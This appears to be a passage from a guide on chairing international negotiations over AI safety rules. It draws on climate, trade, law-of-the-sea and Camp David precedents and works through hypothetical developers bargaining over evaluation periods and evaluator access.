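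A summary also leaves the chairs free to decide what counts as agreement. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that "the Co-Chairs observed four areas of emerging convergence". These are the promise of AI if countries weigh it against the risks, the gaps between countries in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. Under the last, the co-chairs describe the UN as a distinctive place to convene that work, a conclusion that favours the UN, the meeting's host.

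None of the four deals specifically with testing or controlling advanced systems, although safe and trustworthy AI was one of the Dialogue's main themes. Governments may have disagreed about it, or the co-chairs may have judged that a vaguer summary would cause less trouble. An outsider can't tell which, because a summary doesn't record who objected to what. This gives co-chairs the kind of hidden influence that Tallberg describes, even if López and Tammsaar had no wish to use it.

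Aneja and Gupta describe the United States as absent or marginal, but Tanner and colleagues report that a White House science adviser, Katie Strickland, gave a speech, so the country was represented, though at a low level. A summary can still be useful without senior American involvement, but a negotiated agreement on advanced AI would mean little without the country whose companies lead the field.

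The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Aneja and Gupta want the Dialogue to move towards obligations for companies and governments, but acknowledge it has no legal authority to impose them. A more modest step would be to let the next co-chairs explore one narrow question in confidence, such as what counts as a serious incident, and report only whether a deal looks possible.

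### AI summits with a new host each time

In the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park, by contrast, each host government chooses the theme, leads the drafting and seeks as many signatures as possible. Governments decide whether to endorse the main declaration, whereas the Dialogue's summary does not need their endorsement.

| Summit | Host | Who signed the main texts | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
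| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No major power taking part |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Ten countries and the EU at leaders' level; 27 countries and the EU at ministers' level | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India | About 60 countries, including China | United States and United Kingdom |
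| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Dozens of countries and organisations, including the United States and China | No major power taking part |

Hosts have used their scheduling power to change the theme of the AI summits. Mint's *With China and the US locked in an AI race*, an opinion article, points out that "safety" was in the title at Bletchley but had gone by Seoul, and that Paris was about "action" and New Delhi about "impact". A summit host can change the subject altogether because it inherits much less than a new EU Presidency, which takes over laws already under discussion and can delay them but can't easily drop them.

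The host's power over the text is weaker, because governments that dislike it can refuse to sign. Britain started the summit series but didn't sign the Paris declaration, saying that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't do enough on national security. A host can win back signatures by making the text vaguer. Mint describes the New Delhi Declaration as non-binding and so empty that dozens of governments could sign it without changing anything. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how well a host brokered the talks.

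Rotation also brings few of its usual benefits here. Governments can't be sure that they will be offered a turn as host or that the series will last long enough for them to take it, so they have less reason to be patient with the current host. A host that has promised a declaration also can't credibly threaten to quit, so the parties can hold out for weaker wording until the last evening.

AI100, a Stanford University project that assesses the state of AI every five years, published a report on 10 November 2026. Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), citing the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri, says the report found that international talks on AI safety had brought no progress. The report describes summits, treaties and declarations as fragmented, and says the declarations have no legal force or effect on norms. It also finds that attention has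 shifted from safety to economic benefits, and doubts that the leading countries would follow any rules, because the United States and China each treat AI as a race they must win.

The criticism of the declarations is largely fair, but "no progress" goes too far. At Bletchley, governments also backed an international scientific report on AI safety, which has continued under later hosts. The report required experts to assess evidence rather than rivals to make concessions, and it didn't depend on the next host's choice of theme. The point about the United States and China is also more a criticism of the parties than of the chairs. If both governments prefer racing to any agreement the other would accept, a better host would have made the failure clearer but would not have secured a deal.

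Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. It has no leading AI developer to protect, and it has long experience of hosting other countries' negotiations. It could ask governments now to agree on a chair and a single question, and to let the chair hand unfinished work to the following host. It could also announce in advance that the summit may end without a declaration, so that nobody can use the deadline to weaken the text.

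## Holding the private consultations

A chair's formal powers are mostly procedural, such as opening and closing sessions, limiting speaking time and ruling on points of order. The usual rules of a UN conference don't entitle her to ask Alder in private what it could accept, so she can do it only while the parties let her. Walker and Biedenkopf (2020), in *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?*, compared two UN climate conferences and concluded that governments allow this informal work only when they trust the chair.

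Odell (2005) studied chairs at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and sorted their tactics by forcefulness. The mildest are observing, diagnosing and communicating. Formulating proposals is more forceful, and occasionally chairs become directive or manipulative. Private consultations are mainly for diagnosis, so a chair who starts promoting a compromise in the first meeting will learn less.

### The first round of meetings

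A deal may be worth little without the most powerful parties, which is a reason to meet them first. *How France Delivered COP21* (Tørstad, 2026) recommends working intensively with them before a conference opens. But if the other parties hear about meetings they weren't offered, they may conclude that the deal is already done. The chair can avoid this by offering every party a meeting of the same length and publishing the timetable. The order then matters less, provided that she asks everyone the same questions and doesn't test her own ideas until the round is over. Otherwise the last party she sees will be responding to whatever the first one suggested.

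The chair should travel if she can. In Apolitical's *A COP conversation with Paul Watkinson*, the climate negotiator says that governments always appreciate it when someone comes to their country to listen.

A confessional should include few people, because a negotiator will find it harder to depart from her instructions in front of colleagues. A guide for presiding officers from the UN's climate secretariat (UNFCCC, 2025) describes meetings of heads of delegation that typically admit one representative per party, sometimes with one expert. The same limit would suit Alder. Its policy chief, who has staked her reputation on 30 days, will probably say more with one engineer beside her than with a lawyer and a press officer. The secretariat suggests that a chair consulting a bloc let the bloc choose who speaks for it.

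Before asking anything, the chair should explain what she will do with the answers. A workable rule is that she may use them to write proposals, but will not pass them on or say whose they were without permission. She should also admit that this promise has limits, because leaving out a name doesn't hide the source when there are only two parties. If she tells Birch that "someone" could accept 65 days, Birch will know she means the other party.

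A chair can report more when there are many parties. According to Third World Network, an organisation that follows trade talks, a facilitator of discussions on reforming the WTO told its 166 members that their concerns ranged from difficulty in taking part to "seemingly perpetual impasse in negotiations". He did not attribute any of these concerns to a particular member. A chair can also end each meeting by asking what she may repeat, then reading the answer back.

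The chair needs a written record, because ten developers' positions on five issues are too many to remember. A grid with a row for each party and a column for each issue is enough if it shows where each party has refused to move, been flexible or not yet answered. It is safer to keep each party's exact limits in a single copy that only the chair can open. If a developer describes a weakness in its security, she should not write it down.

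The chair usually learns more from several short meetings than from one long one, since she can compare the answers. She should consult the parties again after each draft, and whenever a party gets new instructions. Other work can continue during the consultations. At the UN climate talks in Bonn in June 2025, the chairs consulted on one disputed item, finance from developed countries, while delegates continued to discuss texts on other subjects, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 23 June 2025* (2025) records.

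### Why not simply ask for the limit?

"What is the worst deal you would accept?" is a poor opening question, because Alder gains by understating its limit if the chair tends to split the difference. The lie is also hard to take back, since a negotiator who has told the chair that 55 days is the absolute maximum must contradict herself to accept 60. In theory, a chair can make an honest answer worthwhile, but only if she commits in advance to a rule for using it and is willing to sometimes let a deal fail.

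The party may not know its limit. Walker and Biedenkopf, drawing on Odell, point out that delegations in global talks can hardly calculate what a deal is worth to them because so many issues and positions are changing at once.

A chair does better to start with what a party needs and why. If she asks what would go wrong with a 60-day review, she may learn that Alder has promised a customer a new model in March. A later starting date for the rule might solve the problem. Watkinson warns that the interests behind a public position are not easy to uncover and that a chair can always misjudge them.

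The chair can then ask each party to rank the issues, which is quick but crude. Alder will put the length of the review first, but the chair won't learn from this how many days Alder would concede to win on another issue.

### Choices between packages

The chair can find this out by asking each party to choose between complete packages. In the two-issue version of the dispute, Alder wanted 45 days and put 8 of its 10 points on length, while Birch wanted 75 days and put 8 on publishing the testers' reports. The chair offers them these choices in separate meetings:

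| Who chooses | Package chosen | Package rejected | What the chair learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 65 days, reports to the regulator only | 60 days, reports published | Confidentiality is worth more than 5 days to Alder |
| Alder | 60 days, reports published | 70 days, reports to the regulator only | It is worth less than 10 days |
| Birch | 45 days, reports published | 75 days, reports to the regulator only | Publication is worth more than 30 days to Birch |

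The exact figure for Alder is 7.5 days, because 30 days are worth 8 points to it and confidentiality is worth 2. The chair doesn't need that precision. She can tell from three answers that Alder should get the short review and Birch should get publication, and neither company has told her the worst terms it would accept.

Lying about priorities is also riskier than lying about a limit. If Alder pretends to care most about confidentiality, the chair may give it confidentiality and a 75-day review, which leaves it with 2 points instead of 8. Alder can still gain by lying if it can guess Birch's answers, as in the negotiator's dilemma. The chair should therefore question both companies before she proposes anything, and tell neither what the other chose.

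### Conditional offers and limits at home

A chair can use conditional questions to bring the parties closer to a deal. The chair might ask Alder, "If Birch agreed to 45 days, could you accept publication?" Alder can say yes without conceding anything, because Birch has not agreed to 45 days. But Alder may assume that Birch has already offered 45 days. If the chair asks several such questions in every meeting, including some about terms that no party has suggested, Alder can infer less from any one of them.

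A chair can also use a draft to find out what the parties want. Blavoukos and Bourantonis (2011), in *Chairs as policy entrepreneurs in multilateral negotiations*, describe how the United States and the Soviet Union did this in the 1960s, when they jointly chaired the talks that led to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each proposed a draft that suited itself, partly to learn what the non-aligned countries wanted. Those countries criticised both drafts, but their objections revealed that they had no common position, which weakened them in the rest of the talks. A party can therefore reveal useful information by responding to a draft, even if it never states its limit.

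Negotiators sometimes refuse wording because they would have to defend it at home. On the last day of the 2015 Paris climate conference, US Secretary of State John Kerry told the French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, that the United States could not accept the final text because one sentence said that developed countries "shall" take the lead in cutting emissions. An earlier version had said "should", and the stronger word would have required approval from a hostile Senate. The French said the change was a mistake by overworked staff and restored the old wording. A chair can keep such words out of her draft by asking early which ones would force a vote in parliament or a new decision by a company's board.

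In talks that work by consensus, the chair can also ask whether a party would formally object to a clause or only put its reservations on record. The climate secretariat explains that, under UN practice, a government can state a reservation without blocking the decision. From the party's answer, the chair can tell which terms it would reject and which it only dislikes.

### Testing the answers

The simplest test is to ask about the same thing in a different way at a later meeting. If Alder valued confidentiality at less than 10 days in March and more than 20 in April, either one answer was tactical or something has changed. The chair should ask what happened before assuming Alder lied, because a new chief executive or a rival's release can change a company's priorities.

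A party's allies often have a good idea of how much it can concede. The chair can ask them what they expect it to accept, as long as she doesn't mention what the party told her. She should also ask the party itself what its allies would think if it said yes.

Individual answers can mislead when parties belong to a bloc. In 1997 Malaysia's UN ambassador, chairing a working group on Security Council reform, met 165 of the UN's 185 members and then proposed a plan. Most countries in the Non-Aligned Movement had individually wanted similar reforms, but they rejected his plan as a group because deciding which of them should get permanent seats would have split the movement. Some accused him of abusing his office. Blavoukos and Bourantonis list him among the chairs who failed.

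A chair also needs people who can tell her whether a technical claim is plausible. Depledge (2007), in *A Special Relationship*, argues that chairs and the secretariat in climate talks depend on each other, since the chair has the authority to lead and the secretariat has the knowledge that makes her leadership effective. In talks on AI, such staff could tell her whether a set of safety tests really takes 60 days. Some claims are much easier to check than others:

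| What a party tells the chair | How she can test it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "Better security would cost us $40 million" | Suppliers' quotes; an independent engineer | Whether the company would pay if it had to |
| "Our model can't do anything that dangerous" | A neutral laboratory repeats the evaluation | Whether a different test would get another result |
| "A delay would lose us our biggest customer" | An adviser reads the contract in confidence | Whether the customer would wait |
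| "Our parliament would never approve this" | Recent votes; conversations with legislators | How hard the government would try to persuade them |
| "We will walk out" | Propose the terms and see | Everything until then |

When the chair can't check a claim, she can suggest ways to solve the problem it describes. If Birch says it can't afford better security this year, she can ask whether it would accept the duty from next year, or with help towards the cost. A party that turns down every solution probably has another reason for refusing. That reason may still be a good one. For example, Birch could have a security weakness that it is afraid to describe even to her.

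### Copenhagen and Paris

The two conferences that Walker and Biedenkopf compared both aimed for a global climate agreement that about 195 governments would adopt by consensus. Denmark presided over the first, in Copenhagen in December 2009, and its preparations began well. Its climate ministry consulted governments around the world, and its lead negotiator, Thomas Becker, had good relations with many developing countries. But officials in the prime minister's office thought the UN process was too slow. They secretly held their own consultations with a few developed countries and their allies in the developing world, and Becker left in October.

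A week before the conference, the Danes invited 20 to 30 governments to a secret meeting about a compromise text. The climate minister feared a leak, but the United States, China and Russia wanted to see the text in advance, so the Danes sent out copies. On the second day of the conference, somebody leaked a version to *The Guardian*, and delegates thought it favoured the United States. International Business Times reported that Yvo de Boer, then the head of the UN climate secretariat, pointed out that one of the critics, who represented the developing countries, had attended the meeting himself. Governments that attend a private meeting won't necessarily defend what comes out of it.

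The parties then refused to let Denmark mediate. They turned down its request for a small closed group to break the deadlock, and in the second week they rejected its compromise text without reading it. An experienced negotiator told Walker and Biedenkopf that the proposal was balanced and realistic, but that nobody trusted the Danes any more. A group of 28 leaders tried to write another text, and President Obama agreed on the final version with the leaders of Brazil, South Africa, India and China. A handful of governments then blocked its adoption. Tørstad cites an analysis of government statements in which criticism of the procedure outnumbered praise by nearly four to one.

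France, which presided in 2015, studied these mistakes. In the year before the conference, Fabius made about one trip round the world each month. The government also sent four roving ambassadors, chosen for their knowledge of people and regions rather than climate policy, to visit other governments and hear their concerns. France promised "no surprises", and during the conference it offered any delegation a confessional at any hour.

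These meetings were short, and the French said little. A Dutch negotiator recalled that it was hardly a conversation, but that the French were listening. Teams of regional experts tracked each country's changing position, including its red lines, where it was flexible, and which compromises might work. The French also gave jobs to negotiators with a reputation for being difficult. Claudia Salerno of Venezuela, who at Copenhagen had banged her nameplate on her desk in protest until her hand bled, led the talks on the preamble in Paris.

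On 9 December, in the second week, the French presented a revised draft at 3 p.m., closed the session at once so that governments could study it, and heard first reactions at 8 p.m., according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Paris Highlights* (2015). The next day they gathered more views, presented another draft at 9 p.m. and held talks through the night on the unresolved issues, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. A reaction to a particular sentence is more useful to a chair than a general position, because she can see from it what to change.

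For the final two days, Fabius asked governments to work entirely in private. This was very unusual for UN climate talks, but the governments agreed, and on 12 December they adopted the Paris Agreement. The French had settled many of the hardest disputes in small meetings and kept the results to themselves until the end. What they had learned also gave them influence over the outcome. The French could have proposed a weaker text that everyone would have accepted, but they chose the most ambitious one that respected every government's red lines.

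But France had an easier task than Denmark. The United States and China had issued a joint declaration on climate in 2014, renewable energy had become much cheaper, and each country could now set its own target. Walker and Biedenkopf regard trust in the chair as one of several necessary causes, but two conferences are too few to determine how much it contributed. Their interviewees also knew how each conference had ended, which may have affected their memories. The rejection of the Danish text is stronger evidence, because governments cited a lack of trust at the time and had not read the text, although the leaked version had given them some idea of it.

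### Signs that consultations are failing

A leak does the most damage when it reveals that some parties saw a text before others. Denmark could have lowered the risk by showing its draft only in the meeting room and collecting the copies afterwards. Smaller leaks are harder to notice. Possible signs are that a party answers a question the chair hasn't asked yet, or that a newspaper prints a phrase she used in only one meeting. Once a text has leaked, the chair should give it to everyone immediately and explain its purpose.

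Private consultations can also fail less visibly, when parties only repeat their public positions. They may refuse to discuss hypothetical offers or send someone too junior to depart from those positions. Asking again won't help much, but the chair can offer a choice of packages, ask to meet someone more senior, or find out whether the party has stopped trusting her. When Denmark dropped its promise to seek a legally binding agreement, Brazil, South Africa, India and China responded by sticking rigidly to the formal rules.

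Small delegations are easy to leave out. If a chair gave each of 195 governments 15 minutes, one round would take almost 49 hours. France could manage this because it had an exceptionally large diplomatic service, and Tørstad warns that a chair without enough staff will struggle to copy France. Small delegations can't attend several meetings at once and may not ask to meet the chair, so she may first hear their objections at the closing session. If she kept a log of whom she had met, and for how long, she could see earlier whom she had neglected. In talks on AI, these would probably be start-ups and countries with no large developer.

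Alder may also begin to suspect that the chair is repeating what it tells her. It may then give shorter answers after she has visited Birch, or keep asking what Birch said. Even a false suspicion can do harm, because Alder can't tell whether the chair betrayed it or Birch guessed well. The chair's best defence is to be equally discreet about Birch. If she shares a little gossip about Birch to win Alder's confidence, she gives Alder a good reason to withhold its own secrets from her.

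Holding private consultations takes patience. *Presiding Officers*, a chapter on climate talks, opens by quoting Veit Koester, who chaired the negotiations on a UN treaty on biosafety. He said that a chair's roles range from "spiritual adviser or psychologist (weeping delegates!)" to dictator.

### How much should outsiders see?

The practical case for secrecy is strong. Walker and Biedenkopf write that governments in UN climate talks don't move from their stated positions in public and converge only in small closed meetings. A negotiator who suggests a concession in public can face criticism at home even if the other side never takes it up.

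Most of the people whom AI safety rules would affect will not take part in the negotiations. They can't contradict a developer that tells the chair a test is impossibly expensive, and they can't see whether the chair has favoured anyone.

Private consultations can also shut out other governments. In January 1992 Britain held the presidency of the UN Security Council and wanted Russia to take over the Soviet Union's permanent seat without a wider debate about reform. It consulted the other permanent members privately, then called the Council's first summit of national leaders, officially to discuss the Council's role after the Cold War. The British president of the meeting used his welcoming address to commit the Council to accepting Russia. Countries that wanted seats of their own were unhappy but did little. This worked because Britain had consulted the governments that held vetoes.

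Secrecy also makes the method harder to evaluate. Blavoukos and Bourantonis write that undisclosed information is, in theory, a chair's most important asset. But in the four UN cases they studied, they could not prove or disprove that it made a difference, because most of the exchanges were informal and private.

A chair can reduce the conflict by being open about the process while keeping the answers secret. Under the climate secretariat's guidance, small closed groups can't take decisions, and the presiding officer must make sure the full body hears the outcome and can challenge it. Before the 2021 conference in Glasgow, the governments in charge published a written account of their informal consultations on finance (UNFCCC, *Covering summary of Presidencies' informal work on climate finance*, 2021). During the conference, its president, Alok Sharma, posted public updates on his consultations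 (UNFCCC, *Updates from the COP President*, 2021).

Openness about the process may satisfy the parties without telling outsiders very much. The negotiators whom Walker and Biedenkopf interviewed overwhelmingly called the Paris process transparent, although the French kept the results of their last meetings secret. One spoke of an "atmosphere of transparency", which is not quite the same as transparency. Unlike the public, who could not attend the confessionals, the negotiators had all had a chance to be heard, so they were probably less worried about what others had said.

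In negotiations over AI rules, a chair could treat evidence differently from bargaining positions. If she relies on a developer's figures to justify a clause, she should publish them or, if publication would expose a security weakness, ask an independent expert to vouch for them. She can keep secret Alder's limit of 75 days and its willingness to trade confidentiality for a shorter review. She should explain this distinction before the first meeting, because a company that expected her to keep everything secret would have good reason to feel betrayed.

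## Writing and revising the compromise text

After the first consultations, the chair has private notes, but the parties still have no text to agree on. If each party brings its own draft, they will spend much of their time arguing about which one to start from. The chair can avoid this by writing the only draft and asking the parties to criticise it.

### One draft and many critics

Simmons, in *A History of Roger Fisher’s Single Negotiating Text*, credits this single-text procedure to Fisher, a Harvard law professor who described it with William Ury in their book *Getting to Yes*. It has four steps:

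1. The chair listens to the parties and writes a rough draft that commits nobody, including her.
2. She shows it to each party and asks what is wrong with it. She doesn't ask anyone to accept it.
3. She rewrites the draft to meet the criticisms, shows it again, and repeats this as often as necessary.
4. When she can't improve it any further, she asks every party for a yes or no to the whole text.

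*Overview of the One-Text Procedure*, a short guide, stresses that the parties never write the text themselves. They only explain how and why the current version is unacceptable, which concedes nothing. Each negotiator decides only once, at the end, when she can see everything her side would get in return for its concessions.

Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who taught at Harvard, thought each draft should leave the parties better off than the last, until no change could help one of them without hurting another. In practice, drafts don't always improve so steadily.

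### Camp David, 1978

In September 1978 President Jimmy Carter brought Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel to his retreat at Camp David in Maryland. Their first meetings went badly, so Carter kept them apart for most of the 13 days. The Americans wrote a draft, took it to each delegation in turn and revised it after each round of criticism. Fisher and Ury count about 23 drafts.

One of the hardest subjects was the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967. Egypt wanted all of it back, and Israel didn't want Egyptian tanks near its border. Dividing the peninsula would have satisfied neither country. The text instead gave Egypt all of it but limited the forces it could keep there.

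Nobody found wording on Jerusalem that both leaders could sign, so Carter left the city out of the text, and each leader stated his country's position in a separate letter. The signed text also didn't settle how long Israel would stop building new settlements in the West Bank, and this omission caused more trouble. Carter believed that Begin had promised to build none while talks on Palestinian self-rule continued, but Begin said he had agreed to a pause of only three months.

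Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty the following March. The drafting helped, but Carter could also offer both countries aid, and he warned Sadat that leaving the talks would damage Egypt's relations with the United States. *A case study of mediation as a method of International conflict resolution* (2009) concedes that the event was unique but argues that theorists can still learn from it. A neutral chair in AI talks could use the same drafting method but would have no aid to offer.

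### The law of the sea, 1975

Carter had to satisfy two delegations, while the third UN conference on the law of the sea had about 150. They disagreed about fishing, naval passage and mining on the ocean floor, and their first working session, in Caracas in 1974, produced many rival proposals but no common draft.

In 1975 the conference's president, Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, asked the chairs of its three main committees to write one text each. They handed out the Informal Single Negotiating Text on 9 May, the last day of that year's session. It was called "informal" to show that it bound nobody, and because the session was over, delegations had ten months to study it at home. The chairs revised it in 1976 and merged its parts into a composite text in 1977. The conference went through seven versions in six years, including later revisions and the official draft of 1981.

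The procedure nearly broke down in 1977. Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the committee on seabed mining, changed provisions that a negotiating group had worked out, and the United States declared the new version unacceptable. The following year, the conference barred the chairs from revising the text on their own initiative. Changes now had to come out of the negotiations or win widespread and substantial support in a full session.

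Governments adopted the convention in 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it because of the mining rules and has never joined. Redrafting the text over seven versions had brought most governments to agreement, but it couldn't persuade a government that preferred its alternative to the treaty.

### Three parties and twelve possible texts

A chair may need several drafts even when only two clauses are in dispute. For example, two developers, A and B, and a government, C, might be negotiating how much notice a developer must give before releasing a model and how much access outside evaluators should have.

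A releases models often and already works with evaluators, so it wants short notice and doesn't mind access. B releases rarely. It would like plenty of warning of its rivals' releases, but it fears that evaluators will leak its methods. C wants evaluators to see as much as possible, and some notice, but thinks 90 days would hold up useful products. By asking them to choose between packages, the chair has worked out roughly how much each option is worth to each party:

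| | 0 days | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days | No access | Limited access | Full access | Walk-away point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 40 | 30 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 58 |
| **B** | 0 | 20 | 45 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 5 | 60 |
| **C** | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 60 | 55 |

Each party adds its points for the notice period to its points for access, and signs only if the total reaches its walk-away point. There are twelve possible packages. The next table gives the totals for A, B and C in that order.

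| | No access | Limited access | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0 days** | 40, 40, 20 | 80, 30, 70 | 100, 5, 80 |
| **30 days** | 30, 60, 40 | 70, 50, 90 | 90, 25, 100 |
| **60 days** | 15, 85, 40 | 55, 75, 90 | 75, 50, 100 |
| **90 days** | 0, 100, 20 | 40, 90, 70 | **60, 65, 80** |

Splitting the difference fails because, with limited access, a 60-day notice period gives A only 55 points and a 30-day period gives B only 50. The only package all three parties would sign combines the longest notice with the fullest access, which looks extreme on both clauses.

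Suppose the chair starts with 60 days and limited access. B and C could accept this, but A complains about the notice. The chair cuts the notice to 30 days, and B objects. She restores the 60 days and offers full access, which pleases A and C, but B still refuses. She can see from these criticisms that A would accept longer notice in return for more access, and that B would accept more access in return for longer notice. Her fourth draft, with 90 days and full access, passes.

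However, B and C both did better under the first draft, so the revisions did not steadily improve the text for every party. If the chair had let them treat that draft as a promise, they could have accused her of breaking it. She should therefore say from the start that no clause is final until the whole text is.

If A falsely claims its walk-away point is 65, no package passes. Compared with the deal they could have had, A loses 2 points, B loses 5 and C loses 25. But A doesn't know B's limit when it decides whether to lie. If B would accept 50 points, a false claim might push the chair towards 60 days with full access and gain A 15 points. Weighing that gain against a loss of 2, A would expect to gain by lying if it thought the chance of success was more than about 12%.

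The chair could still offer 90 days and full access as her final text, and A would sign, because 60 points are better than 58. But if A expects that, it loses nothing by lying.

### When to show a text

A chair who writes too early has to guess what the parties might accept, and they may conclude that she had made up her mind before she met them. It is usually safer to begin with a page of questions or a list of elements, and write clauses once she knows which trades might work. But if she waits until the final days to write them, the parties won't have time to consult their governments or boards.

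The law-of-the-sea chairs found that the end of a session can be a good time to release a compromise text, provided that another session follows. Delegates have less reason to make speeches against a text that nobody is about to adopt. If there is no next session, the chair should count backwards from the deadline to decide when to release the text. A developer's engineers might need a week to check a definition, and its board another week to approve the result. Two rounds of revision would then take at least four weeks, even if the chair rewrote the text overnight.

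### Brackets, clean wording and packages

Diplomats put square brackets around words they haven't agreed on. A draft rule might require notice of "[30] [60] [90] days". Brackets show where the disputes are and reassure a party that its preferred wording hasn't disappeared. But they also let parties postpone choices, and ten bracketed phrases that could each stay or go allow 1,024 versions of the text.

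A clean text, with no brackets around disputed wording, shows the parties what a finished deal would look like. They may mistake it for a deal that others have already made, so the chair should label it as her own proposal. It works best once she has a package to test; while she is still mapping disagreements, brackets work better. If she must keep some brackets in a late draft, she can limit them to a few choices that the parties' leaders could settle in one meeting.

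In the example, the chair has to present the changes to notice and access together. If negotiators discussed notice on Monday and access on Tuesday, they would probably get stuck. A would refuse 90 days because nobody had yet offered it full access, and B would then refuse full access because nobody had offered it 90 days.

EU governments also use packages when they negotiate laws with the European Parliament. The Council of the EU's *CMDI Compromise Deliberations Ahead of the Political Trilogue on 25 June* (2025), a paper by the government that held the Presidency, describes one such package on rules for failing banks. Parliament had offered to accept the governments' view that deposit-guarantee funds should be paid back first when a bank fails. In exchange, it wanted governments to accept its position on how the EU's agency for failing banks makes decisions. The Presidency had argued for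 the opposite position on the agency, but it recommended the trade and asked governments to support it.

The paper also includes a way to resolve a dispute over "may" and "shall". Most governments wanted to choose whether to let the funds rescue a bank before it failed, while Parliament wanted to oblige governments to allow it. The European Commission suggested that they "shall" allow it, but only where a fund has adequate management and monitoring. An AI rule could use a similar condition, for instance by requiring full access for evaluators only if the evaluators meet a security standard.

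For each of these points, the Presidency attached possible wording or an outline of the solution. This is more useful than a general plea for compromise, because a government can see what wording it would have to defend at home.

### Using a confidence without exposing its source

Suppose B tells the chair in private that its security is too weak to let evaluators take copies of its models off-site. If she writes an exemption for "developers with inadequate security", everyone will ask who needed it. She could instead require all evaluators to work on the developer's premises, which solves B's problem, applies to everyone and has a sensible purpose of its own.

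If the new clause is the only change since the last draft, B's rivals may still guess the reason for it. The chair can make this harder by introducing several changes at once. She can also show B the wording first and ask whether it reveals too much. She shouldn't invent a false reason for the clause, because a party that found out would doubt her other explanations.

An exact number can also reveal a source. If a chair proposes 73 days, the parties will wonder who gave her that figure, while a round 60 or 90 reveals less. It also helps to keep the text some distance from a party's limit when the other parties' limits allow it, because a text exactly at the limit leaves that party no room if its board asks for one last improvement.

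### How to record dissent

A party may be willing to let a text pass but not to be seen agreeing with every line. The chair can offer it a footnote, a statement in the meeting's report or, as at Camp David, a separate letter. She should first check whether the statement would change what the party has to do. A statement from A that it regards 90 days as unnecessary but will comply leaves its obligations intact. But if A writes that it understands "release" to exclude updates to existing models, it may have exempted most of its products.

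Disagreements about procedure also need to be recorded. Governments negotiating the plastics treaty couldn't agree on when they might vote, so in 2023 they provisionally applied their other rules and agreed on a statement about the disputed voting rule. That let them start work, but they still hadn't settled the question two years later, when they needed a way to break a deadlock.

### Consensus, votes and silence

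When a text needs consensus, the chair decides whether anyone still objects before bringing down the gavel to adopt it. Patricia Espinosa, the Mexican foreign minister, chaired the 2010 climate conference in Cancún and gaveled the text through while Bolivia objected loudly. Other governments applauded her, but if a chair ignored a more powerful country, the agreement might not work without that country's support.

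A vote stops one party from blocking everyone else. The law-of-the-sea conference made voting a last resort by requiring its members to decide first that they had exhausted all efforts at general agreement. The possibility of a vote also changes which text wins. In the three-party example, A and C would outvote B to replace 90 days with 60 and keep full access, which would give A 75 points and C 100. B would get 50 and would prefer no agreement. If the rule needs B's cooperation, the deal fails even though A and C won the vote.

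Under a silence procedure, a government that does not object by the deadline is taken to consent. A government that slightly dislikes the text can therefore let it pass without a speech, while one that wants to stop it has to say so. In May 2024 Belgium, which then held the EU Presidency, used the procedure for a law on European works councils, the bodies through which multinational companies consult their employees. Agence Europe's *Belgian Presidency of EU Council to submit new compromise to Member States* reports that a note of 17 May gave governments until midnight on 23 May to respond by email.

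This was Belgium's third draft. Belgium deleted the word "substantially" because some governments had feared it would let companies consult employees only on decisions that affected them substantially. It also changed a passage on employees' representatives because some countries don't elect them. The Council agreed its position on the law the following month. Silence works well for a text like this, which had already been through two rounds of criticism.

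Issuing a final text is much riskier when large disputes remain. At the COP31 climate conference in Antalya in November 2026, the presidency issued one in the early hours of Sunday, two days after the talks were due to end. Delegations had until 03:00 GMT to object, according to *COP31 climate talks close to final deal, says summit president* (2026), and a session to begin approving the text was due three hours later. The summit's president, Murat Kurum, said he believed that all parties could agree to it. ProPublica's *At a Doomed U.N. Conference, Saudi Arabia and Other Oil States Pushed* reports that a coalition including the European Union rejected the text outright, and the talks collapsed. The drafters had earlier removed wording that encouraged a move away from fossil fuels, so objections were to be expected.

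Silence is also weak evidence of commitment. A small start-up may miss the email, and a large developer may later claim that its board never approved the text. In AI talks, a chair could treat silence as agreement on wording but ask for signatures before anyone takes on a duty.

### The plastics treaty: two texts in three days

In 2022 the UN Environment Assembly asked governments to negotiate a binding treaty on plastic pollution that would address the "full life cycle" of plastic. A large group of countries takes this to include limits on how much plastic the world produces. A smaller group, mostly oil producers, wants a treaty about waste. Talks in Busan, South Korea, were meant to be the last but failed in December 2024, and 183 governments met again in Geneva on 5 August 2025. Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador chaired the Geneva talks.

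Delegates started from a text that Vayas had issued near the end of the Busan meeting. All of it was in brackets, and they soon added more. By 7 August the four working groups had 193 proposals before them, based on adding up the figures in Down To Earth's *INC-5.2 talks in Geneva inch forward, but deep divisions remain* (2025). One of the groups' co-chairs called the result a "Christmas tree", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–15 August 2025* (2025). Halfway through, many delegations asked for a different way of working, but the groups carried on for several more days.

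On 13 August Vayas closed the groups and produced a much shorter draft of his own. SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment agency, says he released it at 3 p.m. and delegates had to discuss it an hour later. The draft contained no article on production, did not mention chemicals, and dropped the reference to the full life cycle. It also made controls on problematic plastic products voluntary.

These omissions outraged the countries that wanted a strong treaty and didn't satisfy the other side either. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 13 August 2025* (2025) records that the United States said the text crossed its red lines. The Arab Group wanted a clear statement of what the treaty would cover. China and several oil producers objected to a new category of "developing countries with financial capacity", whose members might have to pay for others. One delegate called the draft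 "repulsive", though India called it a "good enough" starting point.

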